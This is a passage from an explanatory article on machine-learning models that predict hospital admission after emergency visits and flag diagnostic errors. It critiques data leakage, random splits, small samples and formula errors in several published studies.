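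Transfers may be a bigger problem. HCUP's emergency files include patients whom the department transferred to another hospital. These patients have an emergency visit in one file and an admission, probably on the same day, in the other, just like patients whom the department sent home too early. The published list of exclusions does not mention transfers, and the features include a code for where the patient went after the visit. If transfers stayed in the data, part of the model's AUC could have come from that code. Only about 2% of visits have a positive label, so even a modest number of transfers would make a difference.

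The files also stop at the end of the year. A patient sent home on 28 December and admitted to hospital on 3 January therefore has a negative label. Because the month of the visit is a feature, the model can learn that December visits seldom lead to admission, which is an artifact of the cutoff.

The reported admission rates are inconsistent. Hong and colleagues give 130,705 positive cases for the 7-day window, or 1.3% of the 9,875,973 visits before exclusions. Those cases are 2.4% of the 5,487,722 visits that remained. Elsewhere the researchers put the 14-day rate at 2%, but it can't be lower than the 7-day rate, because every admission within 7 days is also an admission within 14. They may have counted the 130,705 cases before the exclusions. One figure may also belong to a different window, since the data description lists windows of 7, 14 and 30 days while the results cover 3, 7 and 14.

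### From billing records to 3,831 features

Each visit had 152 fields, 102 of them codes for diagnoses, procedures and injuries. Many of these codes repeated the same information in different coding systems, so the team kept only the versions in the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), which groups thousands of detailed codes into a few hundred categories, such as "diabetes with complications". They turned the remaining 106 fields into yes-or-no features. For example, the month of the visit became twelve features, one for each month.

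They then added information about the patient's previous 30 days:

- the number of emergency visits
- the number of emergency visits to the same hospital
- the number of hospital visits
- the number of visits to that same hospital
- the number of other visits with the same main diagnosis category
- the most frequent main diagnosis category

Each visit had 3,831 yes-or-no features in total. Mohammadi, Vahdat and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Data Requirement for Predicting Unplanned Hospital Readmissions*, tested how the length of patient history affects predictions of readmission in 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery. Models that used structured data such as codes and test results improved as the history lengthened to 12 months, then leveled off. Models that used only clinical notes did best with three to six months. Surgical patients differ from emergency patients, but the study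 suggests that a 30-day history leaves out useful information.

The Californian data contain no vital signs or notes, and HCUP warns that its databases lack complete or reliable laboratory, pharmacy and radiology information. The model therefore receives similar inputs for two patients of the same age with similar histories and a dizziness code, even if one of them could not walk straight.

### Four classifiers and a fifth that combines them

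Logistic regression gives every feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that are present:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₈₃₁x₃₈₃₁

Here each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. A second formula turns the score into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose the starting value b₀ is −4, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. If a recent hospital stay has a weight of 1, it raises the score to −3 and the probability to 4.7%. The training algorithm finds the weights that together best fit the known outcomes, so if two features carry the same information, the weight is split between them.

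Naive Bayes starts from the overall odds of admission and multiplies them by a ratio for each feature, which is how much more common the feature is among admitted patients than among the others. If 2 in 100 patients are admitted, the odds are 2 to 98. Suppose recent visits are three times as common among admitted patients and diabetes is twice as common. For a patient with both, the odds become 12 to 98, or a probability of about 11%. This is correct only if the features are independent within each group. People with diabetes also visit more often, so the method partly counts the same evidence twice. This probably gets worse with 3,831 overlapping features.

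The other two classifiers use association rules, which connect a combination of codes with an outcome. A rule's support is the number of training records that contain the combination, and its confidence is the share of those records that had the outcome. For a new record, the classifier uses the longest rule whose codes all appear in the record. If several are equally long, it prefers the one with the highest confidence, according to Hong and colleagues.

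One of the two rule classifiers uses the main diagnosis categories from the patient's visits over 30 days and ignores combinations with fewer than 10 records. The other uses all the diagnosis categories from the current visit and requires at least 40 records per combination.

A final logistic regression weights and combines the outputs of the four classifiers. The team fitted the four classifiers on a random 80% of the visits, fitted the final regression on another 10%, and measured performance on the last 10%, or about 549,000 visits. The final regression needs separate data because it would otherwise give too much weight to a classifier that does well only on its own training records.

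### A worked example that contradicts its own rule

Hong and colleagues explain association rules with seven invented records, in which the letters stand for codes.

| Record | Codes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 |
| 2 | B, C | 0 |
| 3 | A, B, D | 1 |
| 4 | B, E | 1 |
| 5 | A, B | 1 |
| 6 | B, C | 0 |
| 7 | A, B, C | 0 |

With a minimum support of 2, five combinations qualify.

| Combination | Support | Confidence in outcome 0 | Confidence in outcome 1 |
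|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 6 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| A, B | 3 | 33% | 67% |
| B, C | 3 | 100% | 0% |

A new record has the codes A, B, C and D. {A, B} and {B, C} tie as the longest matching combinations. {B, C} has the higher confidence, 100% compared with 67%, so the prediction should be 0. Hong and colleagues instead choose {A, B} and predict 1 with a probability of 0.67. They explain that {A, B} has higher support, but both have a support of 3.

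The slip may affect only the example, but the choice of tie-break matters even more with real data. About 98% of visits do not lead to an admission, so most combinations of codes have a confidence of roughly 98% in "no admission". If the classifier ranks rules by their confidence in the more likely outcome, it will choose a harmless combination over one that led to admission in 60% of cases. If it ranks them by support, it will choose the most common combinations, which are also mostly harmless. Anyone rebuilding the model has to pick a tie-break, because the one the team used can't be determined from the published AUCs.

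### Results

| Classifier | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.810 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Rules, visit history | 0.722 | 0.724 | 0.732 |
| Rules, current visit | 0.720 | 0.719 | 0.741 |
| All four combined | 0.802 | 0.812 | 0.816 |

Combining the four classifiers raised the AUC by only 0.003 to 0.009 over logistic regression alone, so a hospital could use logistic regression by itself with almost no loss in performance. The number of previous hospital visits was among the most important features, and patients with more previous visits tended to get higher scores.

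The AUC rises slightly as the window gets longer. This fits better with a model that recognizes chronically ill people than with one that mainly detects acute illnesses physicians missed. A model of the second kind might do best in the first few days, when those illnesses usually get worse. The rise may also occur because longer windows supply more positive cases to learn from.

### Codes that do not exist yet when the patient leaves

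Hong and colleagues suggest that their model could help physicians decide whether to send a patient home. They acknowledge that billing data are not available at that point, but argue that the underlying information is, at least in theory. This common assumption can be badly wrong. Researchers call it data leakage when a model is trained on information it would not have in practice.

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed how large the effect can be. Using 422,534 admissions at a Boston hospital, they trained three models to predict death during a stay from only that stay's diagnosis codes. The AUCs were 0.971 to 0.976, better than those of published models that also used many other data from the record. The models did this well because coders finalize the codes only after the patient has left or died. Cardiac arrest, brain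 death and "encounter for palliative care" were among the strongest predictors. One model also relied on superficial injury to the cornea, perhaps because clinicians take the time to document a scratched eye only when the patient is otherwise stable.

Among 92 published models that predicted an event within a hospital stay, 37 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that same stay. All used the same two public databases, whose documentation warns against using the codes this way.

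The leak is smaller in the Californian model because the codes for the emergency visit don't describe the later admission. Still, *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* notes that coders usually assign codes after discharge, without recording when anyone made the diagnosis. If a patient returns within three days, a coder may already know about the return when finishing the first record. A physician deciding about discharge has a working diagnosis and a list of complaints, but not the final codes on which the model learned. The model's AUC with only the information available to the physician is unknown.

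The visit history may also leak the outcome. Hong and colleagues describe the 30 days of history in one place as those before the admission and in another as those before the emergency visit. Counting back from the admission would include the index visit, and anything between it and the admission, in the history of admitted patients. Other patients would have no admission to count back from. A safe design counts back from the index visit for every patient.

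Ramadan and colleagues recommend first fixing the moment of prediction, then checking when the record system stored each variable. Other timestamps can mislead. For example, coders mark some diagnoses as "present on admission", but they add this mark after assigning the codes, so a model that relies on it still uses information recorded after the moment of prediction. Late codes are less of a problem when searching past records.

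The timing of a prediction affects accuracy even without leakage. *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model* tested a commercial model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, at a Swiss hospital. The model's AUC was 0.692 on the morning of discharge. In a second group of patients, scores from different points in the stay had AUCs between 0.527 and 0.677. A buyer should ask when in the stay the seller measured the AUC.

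### The same patient in training and test data

Hong and colleagues split the visits at random, without keeping each patient's visits together. Suppose a man goes to an emergency department on Monday and again on Wednesday, and is admitted to hospital on Friday. Both visits have a positive label because of the same admission. The Monday visit may be in the training data and the Wednesday visit in the test data, so the model can score well by recognizing a patient from its training data. Random splits are common in this field. Hong, Haimovich and Taylor (2019), a different team, based at Yale, also split their data at random in *Predicting 72-hour and 9-day return to the emergency department using machine learning*.

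The remedy is to split the data by patient, so that no patient appears in both the training and test sets. *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) describes such a split of 101,766 hospital stays, with 81,613 for training and 20,153 for testing.

How much a random split inflates the AUC depends on the data and the model. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) tested models that detect leukemia from images. Two of them each lost 0.039 when no person appeared in both the training and test data, with one falling from 0.920 to 0.880. Images of the same person may resemble each other more than billing records do, so the figure does not carry over directly. The Californian logistic regression applies one set of weights to everyone and was trained on 4.4 million visits, so it has little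 room to memorize individuals. The rule classifiers are more likely to do so. One of them accepts a combination that occurs in only 10 records, and a single patient may have up to 40 visits, so one person could supply all the records behind a rule.

Splitting by date tests whether a model that learned from earlier patients works on later ones. This is the fairer test because a hospital always uses its model on later patients. Ramadan and colleagues put the first 70% of admissions by date in the training data and the most recent 20% in the test data. They also removed from the test data everyone who had appeared in training. Combining the two steps has a drawback for models that depend on visit history, because it removes many frequent visitors from the test data. A developer can report results with and without the removed patients.

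Hong and colleagues had a single year of data, and their training and test data came from the same months. They planned to repeat the work with other years and other states.

### How accurate such models usually are

Most work on predicting hospital returns concerns readmission after an inpatient stay, which hospitals have long predicted with simple scores such as LACE and HOSPITAL. LACE adds points for length of stay, acuity of the admission, comorbidity (other illnesses) and emergency visits in the previous six months. HOSPITAL uses blood hemoglobin and sodium, cancer care, procedures, the type of admission, previous admissions and length of stay. *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* reports that both scores usually have an AUC of 0.60 to 0.68 on new patients.

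Even with those figures, a score can perform poorly in practice. In *Prediction of 30-Day Readmission in Hospitalized Older Adults Using Comprehensive Geriatric Assessment*, the LACE and HOSPITAL scores both had an AUC of 0.59. At the chosen cutoffs, LACE identified 8.6% of the patients who were readmitted and HOSPITAL identified 15.0%.

Commercial models have not clearly done better. In the Swiss test, Epic's model scored 0.692, close to the 0.703 for an extended version of LACE and the 0.705 for SQLape, another readmission model.

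Models that learn from whole patient records reach somewhat higher AUCs. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026) describes a model that generates likely future events in a patient's record, much as a language model generates the next word. Its AUC for 30-day readmission was 0.799 over 10,000 hospital stays, compared with 0.772 for its predecessor and 0.719 for a conventional model. In *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026), the best newer model reached 0.784 at a large urban center, compared with 0.732 for a conventional method.

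The same newer model predicted death with an AUC of 0.963. In the 90-day study, death was also easier to predict than readmission, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.83 for death and 0.645 for readmission. Records give a fairly good picture of how ill a patient is, but readmission also depends on whether someone at home can help and how readily the local hospital admits people, which records cover much less.

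A high AUC can also reflect weak methods. *Risk Prediction Models for Hospital Readmission After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*, a review of models for patients after a procedure to open a heart artery, reported a pooled AUC of 0.80, but the reviewers judged every study to be at high risk of bias.

By comparison, an AUC of 0.80 to 0.82 from billing codes alone looks surprisingly good. The mix of patients probably explains part of this. An emergency department treats both young people with sprained ankles and 85-year-olds with heart failure, and a model can easily rank the second group as more likely to be admitted. Ranking is harder on a hospital ward, where nearly everyone is seriously ill. The transfers and the random split may also have raised the AUC.

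Models that predict any return to the emergency department do worse than models that predict an admission. Montoy, Tamayo-Sarver and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Emergency Department "Bouncebacks"*, found that patients returned within 14 days after 12.6% of 6.7 million emergency visits, several times the share of visits that lead to an admission. Ghosh, Khezrimotlagh and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions*, used HCUP's emergency data from New York and, despite the title, predicted any emergency visit within 30 days. They had diagnosis and procedure codes and an index of chronic illness, but no age or visit history. Their AUCs were 0.53 to 0.57, barely above chance, and adding more codes hardly helped. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify what caused the difference, but age and previous visits are likely candidates.

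Predicting whether a patient will return remains difficult even with large language models. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TIR-EC*, gave several of them access to emergency records, including vital signs, laboratory results and radiology reports, and separated the training and test data by patient and date. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached an AUC of 0.68 for predicting return within 3, 7 or 14 days, compared with 0.66 for a small model the team trained for these tasks and 0.61 for a conventional tree-based model. The reported sensitivities are consistent with only about 50 to 110 returning patients in the test, so these differences may be due to chance. The best AUC for predicting admission during the current visit was much higher, at 0.89.

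Clinical data can help predict admission after discharge. *Aspiring to clinical significance* describes a model that predicts admission within 72 hours, built from the electronic records of two urban emergency departments. Its AUC was 0.87 at those departments and 0.75 at a third. The lower figure is the better guide for a hospital whose records were not used to build the model. It is also below the Californian result, which has no such outside test.

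### What the model predicts

Predicting admission helps with diagnostic errors only if better care could have prevented many of the admissions. Estimates of how many readmissions after an inpatient stay are preventable vary with the definition. *Preventability of early vs. late readmissions in an academic medical center* puts the share at 15%, with 20% in the first week and 10% later, although the difference may be due to chance. *Preventability of unplanned readmissions within 30 days of discharge* reports one in eight, with diagnostic problems among the major causes. *Incidence of Avoidable 30-Day Readmissions Following Hospitalization for Community-Acquired Pneumonia in France* reports 13.9% of 108 cases. Four reviewers judged each of these cases independently. All four agreed on only 51, and they judged just one of those readmissions avoidable.

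Havranek, Bosancic and colleagues (2026), in *A probabilistic approach to enhance the efficiency of case finding*, applied two definitions of a preventable readmission to the same patients. Reviewers at a Swiss hospital group examined 267 unplanned readmissions and called 58.1% "potentially preventable", which meant only that the readmission was related to a condition treated during the first stay. They judged 10 (3.7%) "most likely preventable". In 5 of the 267 cases, the cause was a missing or wrong diagnosis or treatment.

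The same study found that preventable readmissions were more likely among patients with a low predicted risk of readmission than among those with a high one. Havranek and colleagues scored every patient with a standard risk model (AUC 0.70) and compared the third with the lowest predicted risk (3.2% on average) with the third with the highest (18.7%). The low-risk patients had 6.6 times the odds of a potentially preventable readmission and 8.7 times the odds of a most likely preventable one. The second figure is based on only 10 cases, and the true value could be anywhere from 1.1 to 70.8.

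Illness is enough to explain why a frail patient with heart failure comes back, but a healthy patient's return may mean that something went wrong. Part of the effect may come from the mix of patients, however. The sample included people who had undergone planned hip and knee replacements. They are probably at low risk of readmission, and when they do return, it is often because of a surgical complication, which counts as potentially preventable. Nobody has shown the same pattern for patients sent home from an emergency department, but the reasoning applies to them too.

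The Californian model's AUC of 0.81 is compatible with a threshold that flags about half of the patients who will be admitted and 10% of the others. By a rough calculation, about 6 of every 100 patients flagged at that threshold would be admitted if the base rate of admission is 1.3%, and about 11 if it is 2.4%. Which base rate is correct remains unresolved. Hong and colleagues cite research that attributes 5 to 20% of return visits to possible shortcomings in the first visit. If that range also held for the flagged admissions, between 0.3 and 2 of every 100 flagged patients would have had such a problem, and not all of those problems would be diagnostic. The study by Havranek and colleagues suggests that the true figure could be lower, because the model flags the patients whose return is least surprising.

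The model estimates how likely an adult is to enter a Californian hospital within two weeks, given their history and codes. Hong and colleagues also propose using this estimate to help a department decide whom to telephone the next day. A hospital searching past records for missed diagnoses might do better to read the records of patients who had a low predicted risk but were admitted.

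## Training a classifier on records that physicians have reviewed

A classifier can also learn from physicians' verdicts instead of from admissions. The work usually goes as follows.

1. The hospital runs an e-trigger over its past visits and keeps the suspicious ones.
2. Physicians read a random sample of these and label each one as a missed opportunity or a false alarm.
3. A developer trains a classifier on most of the labeled records and tests it on the rest.
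4. The classifier scores the triggered records that nobody has read, and physicians read only those it flags.

If the trigger is a return to hospital, every patient in the training data came back. The classifier therefore has to distinguish returns after an error from other returns, and can't succeed just by identifying patients who were likely to return, as a model of admissions can. However, the training data include no errors that the trigger missed.

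In *Monitoring Diagnostic Safety Risks in Emergency Departments*, Enayati, Sir and colleagues (2021) planned a variant for four departments at the Mayo Clinic and the University of Michigan. They would match each triggered visit with an untriggered one by age group, sex, clinician, complaint and time of arrival, and have reviewers read a sample of both. The features would include crowding and the number of patients per clinician. The classifier would be trained to distinguish triggered visits from untriggered ones, so its label would still be a proxy for diagnostic error.

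### Dizziness and abdominal pain in Veterans Affairs hospitals

In *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on the reviewers' verdicts. They applied two triggers to Veterans Affairs emergency visits from 2016 to 2020. One found patients with risk factors for stroke who went home after dizziness or vertigo and were hospitalized within 30 days with a stroke or a transient ischemic attack (a brief stroke-like episode). The other found patients who went home with abdominal pain and an abnormal temperature and were hospitalized within 10 days. Reviewers labeled a random sample from each group.

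The team tried logistic regression and random forests. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient's pulse was above a certain value. Each tree trains on a different random selection of the data, and the forest combines their predictions by vote. The random forest did best for dizziness.

| Dizziness | Missed opportunity | None | Total |
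|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 40 | 43 |
| Total | 39 | 43 | 82 |

The trigger alone was right in 39 of 82 records, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 48%. The classifier was right in 36 of the 39 records it flagged, a PPV of 92%, and missed three errors.

| Abdominal pain | Missed opportunity | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 71 | 76 |
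| Total | 31 | 73 | 104 |

For abdominal pain, PPV rose from 30% to 93%, and the classifier missed 5 of 31 errors. The errors in this group included missed infections of the gallbladder, bile ducts and colon.

These figures are among the best published for finding diagnostic errors, but Zimolzak and colleagues pooled training and test records to calculate them because they had so few labels. *Storms prediction* (2008), a comparison of methods on weather data, shows how much evaluating a random forest on its training records can inflate its measured performance. The forest's performance curve was almost perfect on those records, but much worse when the score for each record came only from trees that had not trained on it.

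If the team trained on 70% of the records and the classifier made no mistakes on them, all six mistakes in the dizziness table would fall among about 25 test records, 12 of which contained a diagnostic error. The classifier would have caught 9 of those 12 errors and raised 3 false alarms, so both PPV and sensitivity would be 75%. For abdominal pain, it would have caught 4 of about 9 errors with 2 false alarms, a PPV of 67% and a sensitivity of 44%. This is close to the worst case for such a split, because the team limited the depth of the trees to reduce overfitting (learning accidental patterns in the training data). Even then, the classifier would beat the trigger alone, though by much less than in the published figures. The published confidence interval for dizziness, 84 to 100%, does not account for this problem because it was calculated as if all 82 records were new to the model.

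### About 150 variables and 39 errors

The classifiers could draw on 148 variables for dizziness and 153 for abdominal pain, including laboratory values, vital signs, orders and visit times. With so many variables and so few errors, some variables will match the labels by chance. The team first tested each variable separately and kept those associated with missed opportunities at a p-value below 0.10. Even if none of the 148 dizziness variables had a real connection to errors, about 15 would pass this screen. If a developer screens the variables on all the records before setting some aside for testing, the test records help choose the variables and no longer provide a fair test.

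*Predicting ICU Delirium with a Regularized Logistic Regression Model* cites a common rule that logistic regression becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten events per variable. By that rule, 39 errors would support about four variables. Newer methods also account for how common the outcome is and how well the model should perform, but they too can require large samples. *Clinical and Laboratory Prediction of Histopathologically Complicated Acute Appendicitis* gives an example in which a model with 50 candidate variables and an outcome in 22% of patients would need about 1,540 patients, 340 of them with the outcome. Both papers warn that penalties, which hold a model's weights down, reduce overfitting but cannot make up for too little data. Enayati and colleagues based their sample size on only 10 variables.

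Small samples also make individual flags unstable. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) repeatedly trained the same kinds of model on different samples and compared the risks predicted for each person. Predictions near the decision threshold were the most likely to cross it. Predictions varied less with 5,000 training records than with 500, and the dizziness classifier had at most 82. If the team had reviewed a different set of 82 patients, the classifier might well have flagged different patients.

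The labels may also have made the task easier than it would be in practice, because Zimolzak and colleagues trained and tested only on records with clear evidence for or against a missed opportunity. A hospital that runs the classifier on every triggered record will also use it on unclear records, on which physicians disagree.

### What the second visit adds

The variables came from both the emergency visit and the hospital stay that followed. This suits the team's purpose of imitating a reviewer who reads the whole record afterwards, but it means the classifier cannot be used to warn a physician before discharge. The triggers also depend on the later stay.

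The later data can also bring hindsight into the model. If bad outcomes swayed the reviewers, a classifier trained on data about how ill the patient was on return may have learned part of their bias. One way to check would be to train a second classifier on the emergency data alone and measure how much less accurate it is.

A classifier may save little reading when a trigger flags few records. The stroke trigger in the Veterans Affairs review described earlier picked out only 203, which a few physicians could read in less time than it would take them to prepare 148 variables. The savings would be large for a broad trigger, such as any unexpected return to the emergency department, but the evidence there is less encouraging. *Incorporating Machine Learning Driven Factors in the Design of Electronic-triggers* (2026) found only a slight gain from machine learning across 124,053 visits.

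Zimolzak and colleagues named three next steps: adding the text of the notes, labeling more records and testing the classifier on an independent population. No test on an independent population appears to have followed in 2025 or 2026.

### Learning from the words in the notes

Another team had more labels because its hospitals were already reviewing cases for other reasons. Tabaie, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Diagnostic Errors*, used reviews from ten hospitals in the mid-Atlantic United States, where at least one physician and one nurse had examined each case for safety problems. The researchers matched 1,704 patients to 20,848 clinical notes. Reviewers had found a diagnostic error in 126 of these patients, or 7.4%. The review program grew out of a method for studying deaths, and more than half of the patients had died,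 so this isn't the rate for an ordinary ward.

The team turned the notes into numbers with a method called TF-IDF, which gives a word a high value if it appears often in one patient's notes but rarely in other people's:

value = (times the word appears) × ln(all documents / documents containing the word)

If "abscess" appears four times in a patient's notes and in 10% of all documents, its value is 4 × ln(10), or about 9.2. If "pain" also appears four times but occurs in 90% of documents, its value is about 0.4. The method ignores word order, so "abscess" counts the same in "large abscess" and "no sign of abscess".

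This produced 2,227 words, and the team kept the 250 with a statistically significant link to errors. They then compared several kinds of logistic regression. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks the weights. LASSO penalizes the sum of their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Elastic net combines the two penalties.

| Model | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
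|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.885 | 80.2% | 79.7% | 24.0% |
| Elastic net | 0.859 | 80.2% | 74.2% | 19.9% |
| LASSO | 0.846 | 80.2% | 73.3% | 19.3% |

Ridge regression probably performed best because the signal was spread thinly over many words, and LASSO drops weakly predictive words. The ordinary regression flagged every patient and had an AUC of 0.5, so it is a poor baseline.

Ridge regression would have flagged about 420 of the 1,704 patients and caught 101 of the 126 errors, so reviewers would read about four records per error instead of 13 or 14. This is less impressive than the 92% from Veterans Affairs but probably more believable, because Tabaie and colleagues used cross-validation. They trained on four-fifths of the patients and tested on the rest, repeating this with a different fifth each time. However, they seem to have chosen the 250 words using all the patients, so information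 about the test patients probably leaked into the models. At a p-value cutoff of 0.05, about 110 of 2,227 meaningless words would pass by chance.

The words that raised the score most were "abscess", "ascend", "abnormality", "scant", "pair" and "prefer". Those that lowered it most were "post", "select", "gave", "hours" and the stems of "muscle" and "unresponsive". An abscess can be hard to find, so its link to diagnostic error is plausible. "Unresponsive" may have lowered the score because the patient's grave illness was already obvious. "Pair" and "prefer" have no obvious link to diagnosis and may reflect one hospital's phrasing or chance. The terms "misdiagnosis", "missed diagnosis" and "diagnostic error" never appeared in the notes. The closest wording was an occasional remark that there was too little data for a diagnosis.

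A buyer should ask how the models compare with a simple rule, such as flagging everyone admitted to a general care unit, which might have done as well. The team's table of patient characteristics probably swaps the general and critical care rows for the whole group, since only 15% of patients came in through a critical care department. As printed, 114 of the 126 patients with an error entered general care, compared with 323 of all 1,704 patients. On those figures, the rule would have caught 90% of the errors with a PPV of 35%, better than any of the models.

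More labels do not remove the gap between training and test results. In *Applying machine learning and natural language processing to patient safety event reports*, Tabaie, Tran and colleagues (2026) used 7,467 reports that staff had filed about safety problems, of which 1,249 were positive examples. Their best model used XGBoost, an algorithm that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its sensitivity fell from 80% on the training data to 64% on the test data, and its PPV fell from 93% to 87%. The team attributes this partly to overfitting and suspects that the model learned terms specific to the team's own health system.

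That model's task is also easier, because it finds reports in which someone has already described a problem. Its labels are loose. The examples of cardiovascular diagnostic errors include a patient who went too long without an intravenous line. The most influential word was "pacemaker", often because reports described staff having wrong information about whether a patient had one, which delayed an MRI scan.

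### Flagging a diagnosis the model did not expect

A third design needs no labeled errors, which are scarce. The model learns to predict the diagnosis from the patient's data, and the hospital then looks for visits where the recorded diagnosis differs from the prediction. *Predicting Misdiagnoses of Infectious Disease in Emergency Department Visits* (Chapman, Peterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a first version built on Veterans Affairs records. *Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* (Peterson, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) extends it to 104 medical centers and adds the risk of death.

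Researchers trained two XGBoost models on about 2.7 million emergency visits. The first estimates the probability of pneumonia, sepsis, a skin infection, a urinary infection, an upper respiratory infection or no infection. The second estimates the probability of death within 30 days. Both use orders, medications, test results and vital signs from the first 24 hours, along with diagnoses from the previous year. The researchers set aside the last six months of visits and all visits to five randomly chosen centers as test data. The infection model's AUCs on the test data were 0.91 to 0.95.

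The score combines how far the recorded diagnosis is from the prediction with how much the patient's risk of death has risen:

score = |d − p| × max(r₁ − r₀, 0)

Here d is 1 if the record contains the disease and 0 if it doesn't, p is the model's probability of the disease, r₀ is the pre-visit risk of death, based on chronic illnesses, and r₁ is the risk of death estimated from the visit. Four invented patients show how this works for pneumonia.

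| Patient | Recorded (d) | Predicted (p) | Risk before (r₀) | Risk after (r₁) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.80 | 2% | 12% | 0.080 |
| B | 0 | 0.80 | 2% | 2.5% | 0.004 |
| C | 1 | 0.10 | 5% | 15% | 0.090 |
| D | 1 | 0.85 | 5% | 25% | 0.030 |

Patient A may have a missed pneumonia, and patient C may have been treated for pneumonia when the illness was something else. The physician and the model disagree about B in the same way as about A, but B is in little danger, so B's score is low. D ranks above B, even though the physician and the model largely agree about D, because D is so ill.

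This formula differs from the published one, which is (d − p) × max(r₀ − r₁, 0) in the same symbols. The published version gives zero whenever the risk of death rises, although according to the paper only increases count. It would also give a missed pneumonia a negative score. The study's reviewers examined both missed and wrongly diagnosed pneumonias, so the error is probably only in the printed formula, but anyone copying it should correct it.

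### What clinicians found in the flagged visits

Three infectious disease specialists checked the pneumonia scores by reading the records of 130 visits, half from the top of the ranking and half chosen at random. They rated from 1 to 7 whether the final diagnosis was something other than a natural development of the first, and whether a correct and timely diagnosis could have prevented serious harm.

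The scores agreed only weakly with the ratings. Peterson and colleagues found a Spearman's correlation of 0.36 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, where 1 means two lists are in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. Adding the risk of death helped little, since a score based only on the disagreement over diagnosis already reached 0.32 on the first question. Choosing half of the visits from the top of the ranking probably raised the correlations, as extreme cases are easier to put in order. The reviewers also agreed little with each other, which limits how well any score could match their ratings. The paper does not report the share of top-ranked visits that contained an error, so a hospital can't tell how many records it would have to read to find one.

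Some flags were clearly useful. In one case the team treated liver failure and missed pneumonia, and in another a patient thought to have pneumonia or septic shock was having a heart attack. When a high score was clearly wrong, the cause was usually a miscoded diagnosis or a very complicated case, and less often a failure of the model. One patient had probably developed pneumonia after admission. Another was already in hospice care and should not have been in the data.

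### When the model and the physician disagree

The method treats a disagreement between the model and the physician as a sign that the physician may be wrong, but the model learned from physicians' codes. The selective labels problem therefore applies here too, and the model will give low scores to the kinds of visits in which physicians regularly miss pneumonia.

The model's features also include the physician's own decisions, such as orders and medications. An antibiotic or a chest X-ray can raise the predicted probability of pneumonia, and the absence of both can lower it. The method is therefore best at finding cases in which the physician's actions or the test results point to one diagnosis and the codes to another. Some of these cases are diagnostic errors, but many result from careless coding.

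Other errors can go unflagged because the recorded diagnosis includes any code entered up to 48 hours after the visit. If an emergency physician misses pneumonia and the ward team finds it the next day, the record lists pneumonia and there may be no disagreement to flag.

The model is also often wrong. At its standard setting, it recognized 53% of the recorded pneumonias and 31% of the recorded sepsis cases in the test data. By a rough calculation, it missed about 20,000 recorded pneumonias and predicted about 7,000 that nobody had recorded. Weighting by risk of death ranks the dangerous disagreements higher, but it doesn't show whether the model or the record is right.

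Pneumonia may be an especially hard test. CIDRAP's *VA study finds diagnostic uncertainty is common with pneumonia*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, describes a later analysis of 2.4 million Veterans Affairs hospitalizations led by Barbara Jones, a co-author of the 2024 study. Among patients diagnosed with pneumonia on arrival or at discharge, the two diagnoses differed in 57%, and clinicians expressed uncertainty in 58% of the emergency notes. Simon, Fuge and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department*, found that a German hospital confirmed only 663 of 1,385 emergency diagnoses of pneumonia, which is 48%, although the article gives 52%. Two routine measurements, temperature and a blood marker of inflammation, explained only about 5% of the variation in whether the hospital confirmed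 the diagnosis. Physicians already thought every patient in that study had pneumonia, so the measurements could do little to tell them apart, but these are the patients for whom a second opinion would matter most.

The alternative is to compare a physician's diagnosis with a later physician's instead of a model's, as Marcin and colleagues do. *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* describes a system at the University of Utah that gives emergency clinicians this kind of feedback, and it calls the discharge diagnosis an "imperfect reference standard". Patients who go home and stay there have no later diagnosis to compare. A model can predict a diagnosis for every patient, which is the main reason to keep working on comparing physicians with a model.

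Peterson and colleagues wrote that the PPV would have to improve before hospitals could use the score routinely, and that other health systems would need to run their own tests. As of late 2026, no larger clinical check or trial outside Veterans Affairs appears to have followed. Such gaps are common in the field. The scoping review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* found external or multicenter validation in only 5.5% of the records it examined. Some newer work instead uses language models to read the triggered records, as in *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026).

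## Training, testing and setting a threshold when errors are rare

Zimolzak and colleagues trained their dizziness classifier on records of which nearly half contained a diagnostic error. Few hospitals will have a set of records like this. Broad triggers tend to select records with an error rate of a few per cent, and reviewers have confirmed errors in an even smaller share of all emergency visits. This class imbalance makes a classifier's test results easy to misread. The usual remedy, balancing the training data, also distorts the probabilities that a hospital needs to decide which records to read.

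### Six models in one department

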